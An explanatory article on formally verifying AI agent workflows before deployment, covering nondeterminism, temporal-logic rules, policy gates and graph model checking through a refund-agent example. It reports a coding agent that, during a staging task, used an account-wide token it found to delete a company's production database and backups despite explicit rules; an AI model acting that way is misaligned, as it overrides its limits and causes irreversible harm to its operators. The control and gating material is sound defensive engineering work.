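# Formal verification of AI agent workflows before deployment

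## Agents, workflows and what a formal proof says

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system, as its engineers have modelled it, obeys a stated rule in every possible run. An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling on other software, for instance to look up a record or move money. In each of these requests, known as tool calls, the language model names a function and supplies its arguments, and ordinary software carries the request out. The same model can pick different calls from the same starting point, so one good run is weak evidence that the next will be good. Formal verification of agents tries to remove some of this uncertainty before deployment, mostly by proving properties of the steps, permissions and checks around the language model, while the model itself, with its billions of numerical weights, remains unverified.

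Take a support agent that handles refunds for an online shop. It has four tools. `look_up_order` fetches the order, `verify_identity` checks that the customer is who they claim to be, `ask_manager` sends the case to a human for approval, and `issue_refund` pays. The shop wants the agent to obey three rules:

- R1: an identity check comes before any refund.
- R2: a refund above $100 needs a manager's approval.
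- R3: each order gets at most one refund.

### From a fixed graph to an open loop

An agent workflow is the set of steps, branches and tool calls that a language model follows to carry out its task, whether a programmer fixed them in advance or the model chooses them as it goes. Developers often use the word "workflow" more narrowly. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses "workflow" for systems that follow code paths a programmer wrote beforehand, and "agent" only for systems in which the model directs its own process. LangChain, which makes an open-source framework for building both, makes the same distinction. In practice, systems can fall anywhere between the two.

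In the most fixed design, the refund agent could be a simple chain. Code looks up the order, runs the identity check, asks the language model only whether the complaint justifies a refund, and acts on the answer. The model cannot change the order of these steps. Routing gives the model slightly more freedom. It sorts incoming messages into categories, such as refund requests and technical questions, and each category follows its own fixed path. In a looser design, one model breaks the job into subtasks that nobody listed beforehand and assigns them to other models. In the least fixed design, the model uses tools in a loop until it finishes or reaches a step limit. A refund agent built this way could make `issue_refund` its first call.

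*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes this loop as a state machine. The state holds the user's goal, the conversation so far, any stored material, the available tools and the condition of the outside world. The language model produces text from this state, software parses the text into an action, the world returns an observation, and the state updates. Parsing is the important step for verification because it turns the agent's text into a definite tool call that software can compare with a rule.

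### Random choices and open choices

A system is non-deterministic if it can behave differently from the same starting point. This may involve a random choice, where the options have known probabilities, as with a die, or an open choice, where they have none. For example, a customer might send a forged receipt or never reply, and nobody can sensibly estimate how likely either is.

Sampling is the most obvious source of randomness in an agent. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, and software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy refund conversation, with invented scores, in which the agent looks up the order with probability 0.637, escalates the case with 0.202, asks a clarifying question with 0.142 and refuses with 0.019. A setting called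 temperature changes these probabilities. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of a lookup to 0.869, and at zero the software always takes the top-scoring token. A single different token can turn a lookup into an escalation, and the rest of the run then differs because each tool's reply feeds into the next step.

Setting the temperature to zero usually doesn't make an agent repeatable. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports a test in which an open model was asked about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and the other 8 with "New York City". The answers varied because the load on the server varied. A server processes many users' requests together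 in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can slightly change the tokens' scores, which is enough to change which token is selected when two nearly tie. After the lab rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the result, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the same change increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

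Serving software has begun to adopt such fixes, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), but they do not remove every numerical cause. Experiments in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that the number and version of the graphics chips also change a model's answers, and a shop that rents its model from a provider usually cannot control either. Even with perfect arithmetic, runs could differ because order records change, a tool times out, or the provider swaps in a new version of the model. Hydari and Iqbal recommend freezing or replaying all of this when testing whether a run repeats, which helps with debugging but not with a live customer.

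Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured how much an agent's tool calls vary when it repeats a task. Six models, none newer than 2025, each attempted 19 tasks ten times at temperature 1. The simulated tools always gave the same reply to the same call, so any difference between runs came from the language model. Yagubyan compared traces, which are ordered records of the events in a run, here the tool calls and their arguments. Similarity between runs, where 1 means identical, averaged 0.87 for the order of the tools and 0.69 for the arguments. Yagubyan regards the variation in arguments as benign because it did not predict whether a task succeeded. That seems too optimistic for a rule like R2, because refunds of $95 and $105 give the same sequence of tools but only the larger one needs a manager.

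Later models probably still have this problem. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over 24 months and found only small gains in reliability, a measure that includes consistency across identical runs. Consistency alone would not be enough, because an agent could skip the identity check on every run.

The cautious way to model an agent formally is to assume that, at each step, the language model may make any tool call it has access to. A rule proved under this assumption holds at every temperature and under any server load, and it still holds after the provider updates the language model, as long as the tools stay the same. However, the analysis may also find violations that the real agent would commit once in a million runs or never, with no way to distinguish between the two. Adding probabilities to the formal model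 solves this problem, but somebody has to measure them, and an update to the language model can make the measurements out of date.

### A model, a rule and an exhaustive check

A formal proof about an agent needs a simplified mathematical description of the system, called a model (distinct from the language model), and a specification, which is the rule written in a formal language. The proof is an exhaustive check that no run of the model breaks the rule. The most common automatic method is model checking, which explores every state the model can reach.

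The refund agent is small enough to check by hand. Suppose each conversation concerns one order and one fixed sum. Checking R1 to R3 then requires only four yes-or-no facts: whether the sum is above $100, whether the customer has passed the identity check, whether a manager has approved the refund, and whether the shop has sent the money. These give 16 possible states. If the language model may call any tool at any time, the agent can reach all 16, including those in which the shop has paid an unverified customer. The check therefore produces a counterexample, a concrete run that breaks the rule. Here the run is a single call to `issue_refund`.

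The programmer can add a gate, which is software outside the language model that checks each tool call before it runs and can block it. This gate blocks `issue_refund` unless the identity check has succeeded, a manager has approved any sum above $100, and no refund has yet been issued. With this gate, the agent can reach only 11 of the 16 states. The other five are exactly those in which the money has been sent without the identity check or without an approval required by R2. The gate also blocks a second payment once the shop has paid, so all three rules hold in every run. The proof does not assume that the language model behaves sensibly. If the programmer had left out the gate's last condition, the check would have produced another counterexample, this time to R3, in which the agent verifies the customer, pays, and pays again.

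The proof covers only the 16-state description. That description records "identity check passed" as a single fact, without recording which customer passed. If a stranger takes over the conversation after the check, R1 still holds in the model, but the shop pays the wrong person.

Unlike a proof about a model of the agent, a test runs the real agent, including its language model, so it can expose something that the modeller left out. But it covers only the runs that somebody tries, and a rare error is more likely to occur when an agent acts many times. In December 2026, ITWeb reported a calculation by Matt Garman, the chief executive of Amazon Web Services, that an error rate of 0.1% leaves about a 35% chance of success over 1,000 loops. The figure is nearer 37% if errors are independent of one another. Garman was launching Greenlight, a product that checks agents' actions against formal rules,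 and told the audience that mathematical logic leaves an agent no way to break a specified rule. If the proof is sound, that is true for the specified rules and the actions that the check covers, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the rest of the agent's behaviour.

### Safety and liveness

R1, R2 and R3 are all safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. A violation occurs at a definite point in the trace, and nothing later in the run can undo it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that every customer who is owed a refund gets one. Its violation cannot be established from a finite part of a trace, because the refund might still come at the next step. However, agents commonly have a step limit, so "eventually" becomes "before the run ends", which can be checked on a finite trace.

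A gate that only allows or blocks calls can enforce safety properties but does little for liveness. It can stop a payment, but it cannot make the language model request one. An agent that never does anything obeys R1 to R3, but the customer with the broken kettle gets nothing. Writers on agents do not always distinguish the two terms. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, defines a plan's safety property as any formula in temporal logic (a formal language for rules about the order of events), which also covers liveness.

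### Four moments for a check

Dantas and colleagues sort checks by whether they happen before execution, at run time, or after execution. Checking before execution can mean checking a workflow's design or checking one particular plan, so there are four points at which a check can happen. Checking a design and checking a plan are very different tasks for anyone who wants to finish the work before deployment.

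A proof at design time covers every run that the workflow's graph allows, and developers can complete it before any customer writes in. But the proof requires a graph of the steps. Of the 38 studies in the survey, 15 check before execution, and most of those require a finite workflow specified in advance. For an agent in an open loop, the graph allows any tool at any time, so almost everything depends on the gate.

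Some agents write out a plan before they act, such as "look up the order, verify the customer, refund $60." A checker can then examine the whole plan and reject it before the agent refunds any money. Because the agent writes the plan only after a customer asks for something, developers cannot approve it before deployment. They can, however, show that the checker is correct and test it on sample plans.

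A check just before each action is based on the concrete call, including the actual sum, but can't account for calls the agent has yet to make. Developers can prove ahead of time that the gate and its policy, the machine-readable rules for which calls the agent may make, enforce R1 to R3 for any call. The gate still has to check each particular refund at run time, while the customer waits.

A check made after the run can use the complete trace but cannot prevent anything the trace records. Before deployment, developers can apply it only to traces from running the agent on test cases. In live service, it is useful for audits and for noticing rules that nobody had thought to write.

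An agent may leave little time for any of this. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the founder, Jer Crane, whose account is reported in Euronews's *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026). The agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. A single call to the cloud provider, Railway, removed the database and its backups, as Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules in the project's configuration, Crane said in a post quoted in Information Age's *Gone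 in 9 seconds*. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, and Crane confirmed the following Monday that the company had its data back.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's version of events in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found an access token on the user's machine. Railway offers tokens limited to a single project, but this one gave access to the entire account. Railway's dashboard gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the API the agent called deleted data immediately, with no way to undo it.

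A design-time proof about the staging task would have missed this unless somebody had included the stray token in the formal model. An audit afterwards would have found the data already gone. A person watching the screen would have had at most nine seconds to read the call, understand it and intervene, and probably less, since a single request did all the damage. The safety rules in the configuration were only instructions to the language model, which did not follow them. A narrower token could have stopped the deletion, as could a gate between the call and its execution, provided the gate was on the route the agent actually took. Railway has since extended the 48-hour undo to its programming interface, so a check after the run may now prevent lasting harm, at least for deletions, though a refund is harder to reverse once the customer has the money.

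## Which rules can be stated formally, and what translation gets wrong

R1, R2 and R3 are English sentences, and somebody must translate them into a formal language before a gate or a model checker can use them. Some rules are easy to translate, and others cannot be translated at all. A translation can also look correct and pass every automatic check but mean something different from the English, in which case the proof succeeds even though the agent still does what the shop wanted to prevent.

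### Seven kinds of rule

Most rules that engineers can state formally for an agent fall into seven kinds, which differ in how much information a checker needs to determine whether a rule is satisfied.

| Kind of rule | Example for the shop | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The agent may read the customer's own orders and nobody else's | The current call |
| Limit on arguments | No single refund exceeds $500 | The current call |
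| Order of events | An identity check comes before any refund (R1) | Earlier events in the run |
| Count or budget | Each order gets at most one refund (R3) | Earlier events, sometimes from other runs |
| Information flow | A customer's home address never reaches an outside email | The origin of each piece of data |
| Eventual completion | Every approved refund goes out before the conversation ends | The whole run |
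| Probability bound | At most 1 conversation in 10,000 ends with a refund to the wrong person | Many runs, or a model with probabilities |

The gate can check an access rule or a limit on arguments using only the current call and whatever it can look up at that moment. To check R2, it also needs some history, because the call contains the sum but the manager's approval came earlier. A probability bound applies to all possible runs together, so no single run can break it.

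How much history a gate must keep also depends on what the shop's database stores. If each order record has a "refunded" field, the gate can enforce R3 by reading that field when the agent calls `issue_refund`. This works only if the field is correct and no two refund calls read it before either has updated it.

This probably explains why few of the rules people write for agents need anything elaborate. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, reviewed the policies of three benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), for an airline's support agent, an in-car voice assistant and an assistant for medical records. They judged that ordinary code outside the language model could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant rules, or 74%. For 88 of the 93, it was enough to check the arguments of a call, fix its format, make the user confirm it, or replace the model's reply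 with a standard text. The other five, all medical, required tracking the order of events or the flow of information.

The 74% applies to rules that were already fairly precise, though. Of the 80 agent safety and security benchmarks reviewed, 49 gave the agent no safety rules, and another 19 gave only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. Language models also wrote the medical policy, partly in response to a request for verifiable rules.

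### Truthfulness, intent and good judgement

The 33 rules that code could not enforce concern the agent's tone, invented information, the order of the conversation, and common sense. A formal rule needs yes-or-no facts that software can read from a trace. If the shop wants its agent to tell customers only the truth, software must check sentences such as "your money will arrive on Friday", which requires interpreting the sentence and having information about the bank. Intent is even harder to check, because an honest customer and a cheat can type the same words. A rule such as "offer compensation when it is reasonable" has no agreed boundary to formalize.

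Engineers can sometimes replace a rule that requires interpretation with a narrower one that doesn't. One airline policy tells the agent not to offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it, and the language model has to decide what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the user's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A gate can enforce that rule in every run, but it would also keep the tools blocked for a passenger who writes "I want something back for the hotel I had to pay for".

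The other substitute is a classifier, a program (often another language model) that reads the conversation and labels it. The shop could require that no refund goes out unless the classifier has labelled the claim honest, and a proof could show that the gate enforces this rule whatever the agent does. If the classifier labels 2% of dishonest claims as honest, the gate lets those refunds through and the rule still holds in every run. The proof covers only the label, so it ensures that refunded claims are honest only to the extent that the classifier is right.

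A simple word search can also be used to decide whether a rule's condition is met. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, translated a clinical policy that lets an agent mark an order urgent only if the user asked for urgency. Their software checks this by searching the user's messages for words such as "urgent", "hurry" and "asap". Unless the search pattern handles negation, the software will treat a doctor's message that "this isn't urgent" as a request for urgency and allow the agent to mark the order urgent. A similar search decides whether the user has confirmed a review of the patient's allergies. Mondl and colleagues left out the rules that would need a real classifier, including whole sections of the policy on clinical reasoning and on refusing misuse.

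### R1 to R3 in temporal logic

Engineers usually write rules about the order of events in linear temporal logic, or LTL, whose formulas are true or false of a single trace. Take one conversation about one order, as before. Let `v` stand for a passed identity check, `m` for a manager's approval, `r` for a refund of any size and `b` for a refund above $100. The formulas combine these events with a few symbols:

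- `¬p` means that p is not the case.
- `p → q` means "if p, then q". It is false only when p is true and q is false.
- `G p` ("globally") means that p holds now and at every later point.
- `F p` ("finally") means that p holds now or at some later point.
- `X p` ("next") means that p holds at the next point.
- `p W q` ("weak until") means that p holds at every point until q does. If q never happens, p holds to the end.

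The shop's rules then become:

- R1: `¬r W v`
- R2: `¬b W m`
- R3: `G(r → ¬X F r)`

In words, R1 allows no refund until the customer has passed an identity check, and R2 allows no refund above $100 until a manager has approved it. R3 requires that once a refund happens, no later event is a refund.

Small changes to these formulas can make them reject acceptable conversations. Many textbooks use the strong until, `U`, which works like `W` except that the second event must eventually occur. With `¬r U v`, a conversation in which a customer only asks about opening hours would break R1, because nobody checks the customer's identity. For R3, `G(r → X G ¬r)` expresses the same rule on the infinite traces of standard LTL. But an agent's run ends, so Dantas and colleagues use a version of the logic for finite traces. There `X` requires a next event, so a conversation that ends with a proper refund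 would break the rule.

Those errors would make the agent stricter than the shop intended. A more dangerous mistranslation of R1 is `G(r → F v)`, or "every refund is eventually followed by an identity check". It contains the right events and connects them naturally, but it accepts a run in which the agent looks up the order, refunds $60 and only then checks the customer's identity.

| Trace | R1 | Mistranslation |
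|---|---|---|
| Refund, then identity check | Broken | Holds |
| Identity check, then refund | Holds | Broken |
| Refund and no identity check | Broken | Broken |
| No refund | Holds | Holds |

The mistranslation even rejects the run the shop wants. It also turns a safety property into a liveness property, so the rule provides no basis for a gate to block an unverified customer's refund.

### How often translation goes wrong

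The first systems for translating English into temporal logic used fixed rules to parse restricted English. Language models, which accept free text, are now the most common approach, according to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026). When they fail, they typically produce a well-formed formula that doesn't match the meaning of the English.

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether language models can translate English descriptions of planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks, into a formal planning language. An algorithm compared each answer with the correct puzzle, allowing for different ways of writing the same thing. Of GPT-4o's answers, 96.1% were syntactically valid and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% described the puzzle in the English text. A planner would therefore have found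 a working plan for more than nine in ten of the wrong answers, but the plan would have solved a different puzzle. After further training on examples, the best model, Gemma 2 27B, reached 34.2%. Dantas and colleagues still rely on these figures when they call specification the bottleneck for verifying agents. However, the models date from 2024, and the test used planning puzzles rather than safety rules.

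Newer models do better on requirements that came from real projects. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026), six models each translated 15 requirements from software specification documents five times. GPT 5.2 was correct in 83% of its attempts, Gemini 3 Pro in 81% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 75%. Across all six models, about a quarter of the 450 formulas were wrong. Reviewers found 32 cases of missing logic and 23 formulas that could be true even when the system broke the requirement.

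The length of a requirement did not predict these errors well. Models handled long requirements with a clear "if this, then that until" structure, but made mistakes on short ones about permissions, exceptions and roles, which are common in rules for agents. One requirement allowed a manual override except under two conditions, and only 17% of attempts translated it correctly. The typical answer amounted to "if neither condition holds, the override is permitted". When one of the conditions holds, the "if" part is false, so the formula is true whether or not the system permits the override. The same mistake would turn R2 into "if a manager has approved, the refund may go ahead", which doesn't restrict refunds that no manager has approved.

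Translation is less accurate when the formula is complicated. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, generated 897 distinct formulas at random and described them in English, partly with the help of language models. With examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 recovered an equivalent formula in 69% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 67%, and accuracy fell as the formulas grew. Random formulas are stranger than most business rules, and some of the English descriptions were faulty. After a manual check, the team rewrote 29% of the paraphrases, which raised the average score by about ten percentage points. But on an older, simpler set of 42 requirements, Opus 4.7 still got only 32 right.

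Translation into formal rules has improved more in syntax than in meaning. In *LTLGuard* (2026), aids such as a grammar filter and retrieved examples raised the share of syntactically valid formulas from a small model, Mistral-7B, from 10% to 92.8%, while the share with the correct meaning rose from 7.1% to 38.5%. Large models still show a gap between the two, but it is much narrower. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 usually wrote flawless syntax when it translated plans for a model checker, but in several cases the translation passed verification without fully capturing what the plan was meant to do.

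### An 88-rule clinical policy in Cedar

Mondl and colleagues, who work at Sondera, a company that sells controls for agents, tested translation on a whole policy. They started from the medical policy of Hong and colleagues, who had coded 23 of its 88 rules by hand. The target language was Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services. A Cedar policy consists of `permit` and `forbid` rules about who may do what to which resource, and a single matching `forbid` overrides every `permit`.

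Gemini 3 Pro wrote candidate rules from the policy, the agent's instructions and the descriptions of its tools. Cedar's software checked the rules for faulty syntax, unknown names, contradictions and rules with no effect. Another language model judged whether they matched the English, and Gemini tried again if either check failed. Separately, Claude Opus 4.7 transcribed further constraints from the code of Hong's medical-records server. Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded runs through the finished rules and counted those in which the rules would have blocked at least one call. Some of these runs came from ordinary tasks and others from users trying to make the agent break the policy.

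They report that the translated rules cover more of the policy than the 23 coded by hand, but they give no count. The appendix prints 39 `forbid` rules, 19 labeled as coming from the policy text and 20 from the server code. One Cedar rule may cover several of the 88, so the count of 19 doesn't refute the claim. Their evidence is that the Cedar rules blocked more runs than had broken the hand-coded rules, but rules that are too strict would have the same effect.

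Sondera (2026) announced in a press release that the rules had blocked every unsafe write in the adversarial runs, 99 of 99. A write is a call that adds something to a patient's record, such as a medication order. The 99 are all the adversarial runs in which the agent attempted any write, safe or unsafe, so a gate that refused every write would have had the same score. The same rules also blocked 253 of the 259 ordinary runs that contained a write.

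Some of the blocks on ordinary runs may well be correct. The policy requires the agent to restate the patient's identity and get explicit confirmation before any write, and the two rules for this fired 416 times each. Other blocks look like translation errors. A rule from the server code, which fired 280 times, says that any priority on a service order must be "stat", the medical term for immediate. But the policy forbids "stat" unless the user asked for urgency, so an agent with a routine order can satisfy both rules only by leaving the priority blank.

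The study did not measure the effect on legitimate work. A replay could hardly do so, because a recorded agent cannot respond to a block by asking the doctor for confirmation and trying again, as a live one can. When Hong and colleagues ran GPT-5 live under their 23 hand-coded rules, it completed 67% of the ordinary medical tasks, compared with 59% using the same tools without the rules. They think the error messages helped the agent correct itself. It is unknown whether the broader Cedar rules would do the same. Mondl and colleagues themselves warn that overly narrow rules lead developers to switch the protection off.

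Cedar also keeps no record of earlier requests. For rules that depend on history, a separate program reads the trace and gives Cedar a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the user has confirmed the write. Cedar's software can analyse the rule that uses this answer but not the program that produces it, so a proof about the rule assumes the answer is correct.

### Checking the specification itself

Software can catch some of these errors, including conflicts between rules, before anyone relies on the rules. Suppose the shop requires a manager's approval for large refunds and also forbids the agent to pass customers' details to staff. R2 then holds in every run, but only because no large refund can ever go out. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests whether at least one request can meet all the conditions for a permitted action. If none can, the system removes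 conditions one at a time until it finds a minimal contradictory set, which it reports.

Another check looks for rules that hold only because they never apply. If the formal version of R2 refers to `refund_order` but the tool's real name is `issue_refund`, no call triggers the rule, and a model checker will report that it holds in every run. Engineers can catch this by using the model checker to search for a run in which the trigger occurs. AutoCedar similarly checks that each condition it writes allows some requests but not all.

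These tests reject only formulas that could not be right under any reading. The mistranslation of R1 passes them because some traces satisfy it and others break it. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 86.2% of the translation system's formulas were well formed, satisfiable and not trivially true, but only 27.8% had the intended meaning.

A person has to clarify what the English meant before the remaining errors can be caught. When a policy lists permitted cases, AutoCedar prompts a reviewer to say whether the list is complete. It also shows each formal condition in plain English beside the sentence it came from. A reviewer needs to check the formal vocabulary too. In one example, a musician lets "band members" download her new album. If the vocabulary defines "band member" as a role that a user either has or lacks, members of any band can download the album, and no later check can find the mistake.

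Vatsa and colleagues tested this approach on 200 access policies with known correct answers. AutoCedar produced an equivalent policy in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model, GPT-6-Luna, wrote the policy directly. AutoCedar works out from the approved conditions which requests the policy must allow and which it must refuse, then verifies the policy against that target. All 197 policies it completed passed this verification, including 19 that were wrong. In 17 of the 19, the target required the policy to allow access that the correct policy refuses. The team has not yet evaluated the system with human reviewers.

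Bayat and colleagues translate each formula back into English with fixed templates and ask the user to approve the result. The mistranslation of R1 would read something like "always, if there is a refund, then eventually there is an identity check", and an attentive shop owner should notice that the order is wrong. Fixed templates seem safer than an explanation from the model that wrote the formula, because that explanation may describe the intended meaning instead of the actual one. Newcomb and Ochoa also recommend drawing the formula as a timeline.

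Replaying recorded runs works well for finding rules that are too strict. The mistranslated R1 would reject every normal refund in the shop's records. According to a comment in the Sondera appendix, an earlier draft blocked urgent orders even when the user had authorised them, and replaying a single run with such an order would reveal that kind of error. Replay is much less reliable for finding rules that are too lax, because it exposes them only if the records contain a violation.

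For those, the shop can look at invented cases. Software can search for a short trace on which two candidate formulas disagree and ask a person whether it should be allowed. For R1, that trace could be a refund followed by an identity check, which someone who doesn't know temporal logic can judge at once. The method works only if at least one candidate is right, and asking several models does not ensure this. In Newcomb and Ochoa's test, four of the six models failed to produce a correct formula for the manual-override requirement in any of their five attempts.

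## Checking the workflow graph before deployment

Once R1 has a correct formula, software can check the formula against a graph of the workflow's design. Each node is a step with a type: a model node calls the language model, a tool node runs a function, a router chooses a branch, and a human node waits for a person. An edge from step A to step B means B can directly follow A.

The check assumes that the language model can make any available choice, so a run may leave a node by any of its outgoing edges. Every real run therefore follows a path that the check covers, and a rule that holds on every path holds in every run, whatever text the model produces.

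Some paths in the graph, however, can't occur in a real run. Suppose one router sends claims above $100 to a manager, and a later router uses the same claim amount to choose between a small-payment tool and a large-payment tool. A claim can't be below $100 at the first router and above it at the second, but the graph doesn't link the two choices, so the check reports a large payment that no manager approved. A developer then has to identify this as a false alarm.

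The argument also depends on the graph containing every edge of the real workflow. An extra edge can cause a false alarm, which wastes time, but a missing edge can make the proof wrong.

### Searching the refund agent's graph

Suppose the shop moves its refund agent from an open loop to a fixed graph, and a developer adds a shortcut that lets returning customers skip the identity check.

```
             start
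               |
       look_up_order [tool]
               |
     customer_type [router] ---- returning ----+
               |                               |
              new                              |
               |                               |
     verify_identity [tool]                    |
               |                               |
             passed                            |
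               |                               |
      assess_claim [model] <-------------------+
          |            |
          |     ask_manager [human]
          |            |
          +-----+------+
                |
        issue_refund [tool]
                |
               end
```

Three more edges lead straight to `end`, from `verify_identity` if the check fails, from `assess_claim` if the model rejects the claim, and from `ask_manager` if the manager rejects it. The graph has 8 nodes and 12 edges in total.

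To check R1, software turns the formula into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that reads events one by one. This automaton needs three states and starts in *waiting*. An identity check moves it to *checked*, where it stays because R1 can no longer fail. A refund before an identity check moves it to *broken*, where it also stays.

The search explores pairs, each made up of a graph node and the automaton's state on reaching that node. It needs both parts because a run can arrive at `assess_claim` with or without an identity check, and only one of those runs can go on to break R1. The search goes through the pairs in the order in which it found them:

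| Pair explored | New pairs found |
|---|---|
| `start`, waiting | `look_up_order`, waiting |
| `look_up_order`, waiting | `customer_type`, waiting |
| `customer_type`, waiting | `verify_identity`, checked; `assess_claim`, waiting |
| `verify_identity`, checked | `assess_claim`, checked; `end`, checked |
| `assess_claim`, waiting | `ask_manager`, waiting; `end`, waiting; `issue_refund`, **broken** |

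The search has now found a violation. By following the pairs back to the start, it prints the path:

`start → look_up_order → customer_type → assess_claim → issue_refund`

If the developer also sends returning customers through `verify_identity`, a new search finds only eight pairs, one for each node, and none is broken, so R1 holds on every path. This conclusion would cover every path even if the graph had loops and therefore infinitely many possible runs, because what can happen after a given pair is always the same and the search needs to explore each pair only once.

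With V nodes, E edges and Q automaton states, there are at most V × Q pairs and E × Q moves between them, so the running time grows in proportion to Q × (V + E). Here there are at most 24 pairs and 36 moves.

The automaton tracks only tool names, not results. If the developer had connected the "failed" edge to `assess_claim` by mistake, `verify_identity` would still come before every refund, so the search would report no violation. To catch this mistake, the graph needs separate nodes for a passed and a failed check.

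### How Agentproof builds and checks a graph

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that automates this procedure. The tool extracts the graph from the agent's program, so developers do not have to rewrite the workflow in the input language of a general model checker. Rewriting an eight-step email workflow for SPIN, a widely used model checker, took about 60 lines.

Agentproof supports four frameworks for building agents, and each describes a workflow differently. A LangGraph program lists its nodes and edges. A CrewAI program lists tasks, and the edges depend on whether the tasks run in sequence or under a manager. In AutoGen, agents take turns in a group chat, so the edges follow the order of speakers. Google's ADK nests agents inside sequential, parallel and looping containers, which Agentproof flattens into one graph.

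In 27 test cases the tool recovered every node and edge, but the cases used simple stand-ins for the frameworks' objects. Its weak point is identifying human steps. In LangGraph it treats a step as human only if the step's name contains a keyword such as "human", so it would label `ask_manager` a model node and report that the shop has no human approval. It would presumably also label a model step called `humanize_reply` as human, which would hide a missing approval.

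Extraction from ordinary programs is harder. In *AGENTFLOW*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran a different extractor on 5,399 agent programs from GitHub. It took a median of 14 seconds per program and produced a median of 208 nodes, including prompts, models and stored memory as well as steps. It also flags agents in which text from a prompt can reach a sensitive tool. Two of the researchers inspected 100 unflagged agents with powerful tools and found nine missed risks. The main causes were tools attached at runtime and custom orchestration code, and omissions of this kind could invalidate a proof.

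One cautious response is to assume the worst about anything the extractor cannot resolve. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called APSIS that does this. APSIS allows for every possible next step if it can list them, and otherwise treats the edge as unsafe.

After extraction, Agentproof runs six structural checks, which need no rule from the shop:

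- A run can reach every exit from the entry.
- Every step that a run can reach has a path to an exit.
- Every step other than an exit has an outgoing edge.
- Every edge out of a router carries a condition.
- The graph contains at least one human step.
- Every tool step names its tools.

When a check fails, the tool prints a path to the defect. In one example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to normal-priority emails but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them, so the workflow would silently fail to send those replies.

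The check for a human step is weak because a workflow can pass it even if no refund goes through human review. A stricter check deletes all human nodes and searches the graph again. Any sensitive tool that the search can still reach can run without approval. For the refund agent, this would flag the direct edge from `assess_claim` to `issue_refund`. But R2 allows that edge for a $20 refund, and the graph doesn't include refund amounts, so checking R2 requires either a more detailed graph or a gate that reads the actual call.

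A structural check might also miss a flaw when the same logic is expressed as a different graph. *Composing Verifiable Conceptual Models via Building Blocks* (Flandre, Nwala and Giabbanelli, 2026) tested twelve structural rules on 48 flawed workflows and on 168 variants with the same logic but a different graph. The checker still detected the flaws after changes such as splitting one agent's task between two agents.

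Agentproof has a language with seven forms for writing rules about the order of events. A developer can forbid an event, require one event to follow another (with or without a limit on the number of steps), require a chain of events, require a condition to hold until some event, or join two rules with "and" or "or". The tool compiles each rule to an automaton and runs the paired search. The automata for the simplest forms need two or three states, and one for a rule with a limit of k steps needs k + 2.

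The search could easily handle R1, but none of the language's seven forms directly expresses the requirement that one event come *before* another. One of the example policies, meant to require approval for deploying software, is `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`. This puts the events in the wrong order, as the mistranslation of R1 does. The policy is even weaker in practice, because the automaton registers a violation only if a second deployment occurs before any approval, so a workflow that deploys once without any approval passes.

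### Defects in test workflows and in real ones

Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows they wrote themselves, most of them with 5 to 12 nodes. Five (reported as 27%) had a structural defect. The defects were two dead ends, an exit that no run could reach, a router with unconditional edges and a tool step with no tool specified. Ten of the 18 (reported as 55%) had no human step when the checker required one.

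They also wrote 15 rules about events and checked them with both the paired search and ten random runs of each workflow. The random runs missed one violation that the search found, an email draft that skipped human review, because none of the runs took the faulty path. The largest search involved only 24 pairs.

The paper reports that verification takes under a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. The supporting measurement, 105 milliseconds, was made on artificial graphs and covers only the structural checks. The paper gives no timing for the paired search, which would probably also be fast, since a three-state automaton gives at most 15,000 pairs for a 5,000-node graph.

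Neither percentage estimates how common these defects are in deployed agents, because the team deliberately put mistakes in the workflows to see whether the tool would find them. Some of the ten workflows without a human step do low-risk work and may not need one. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence from this study as "Very Low", their lowest grade.

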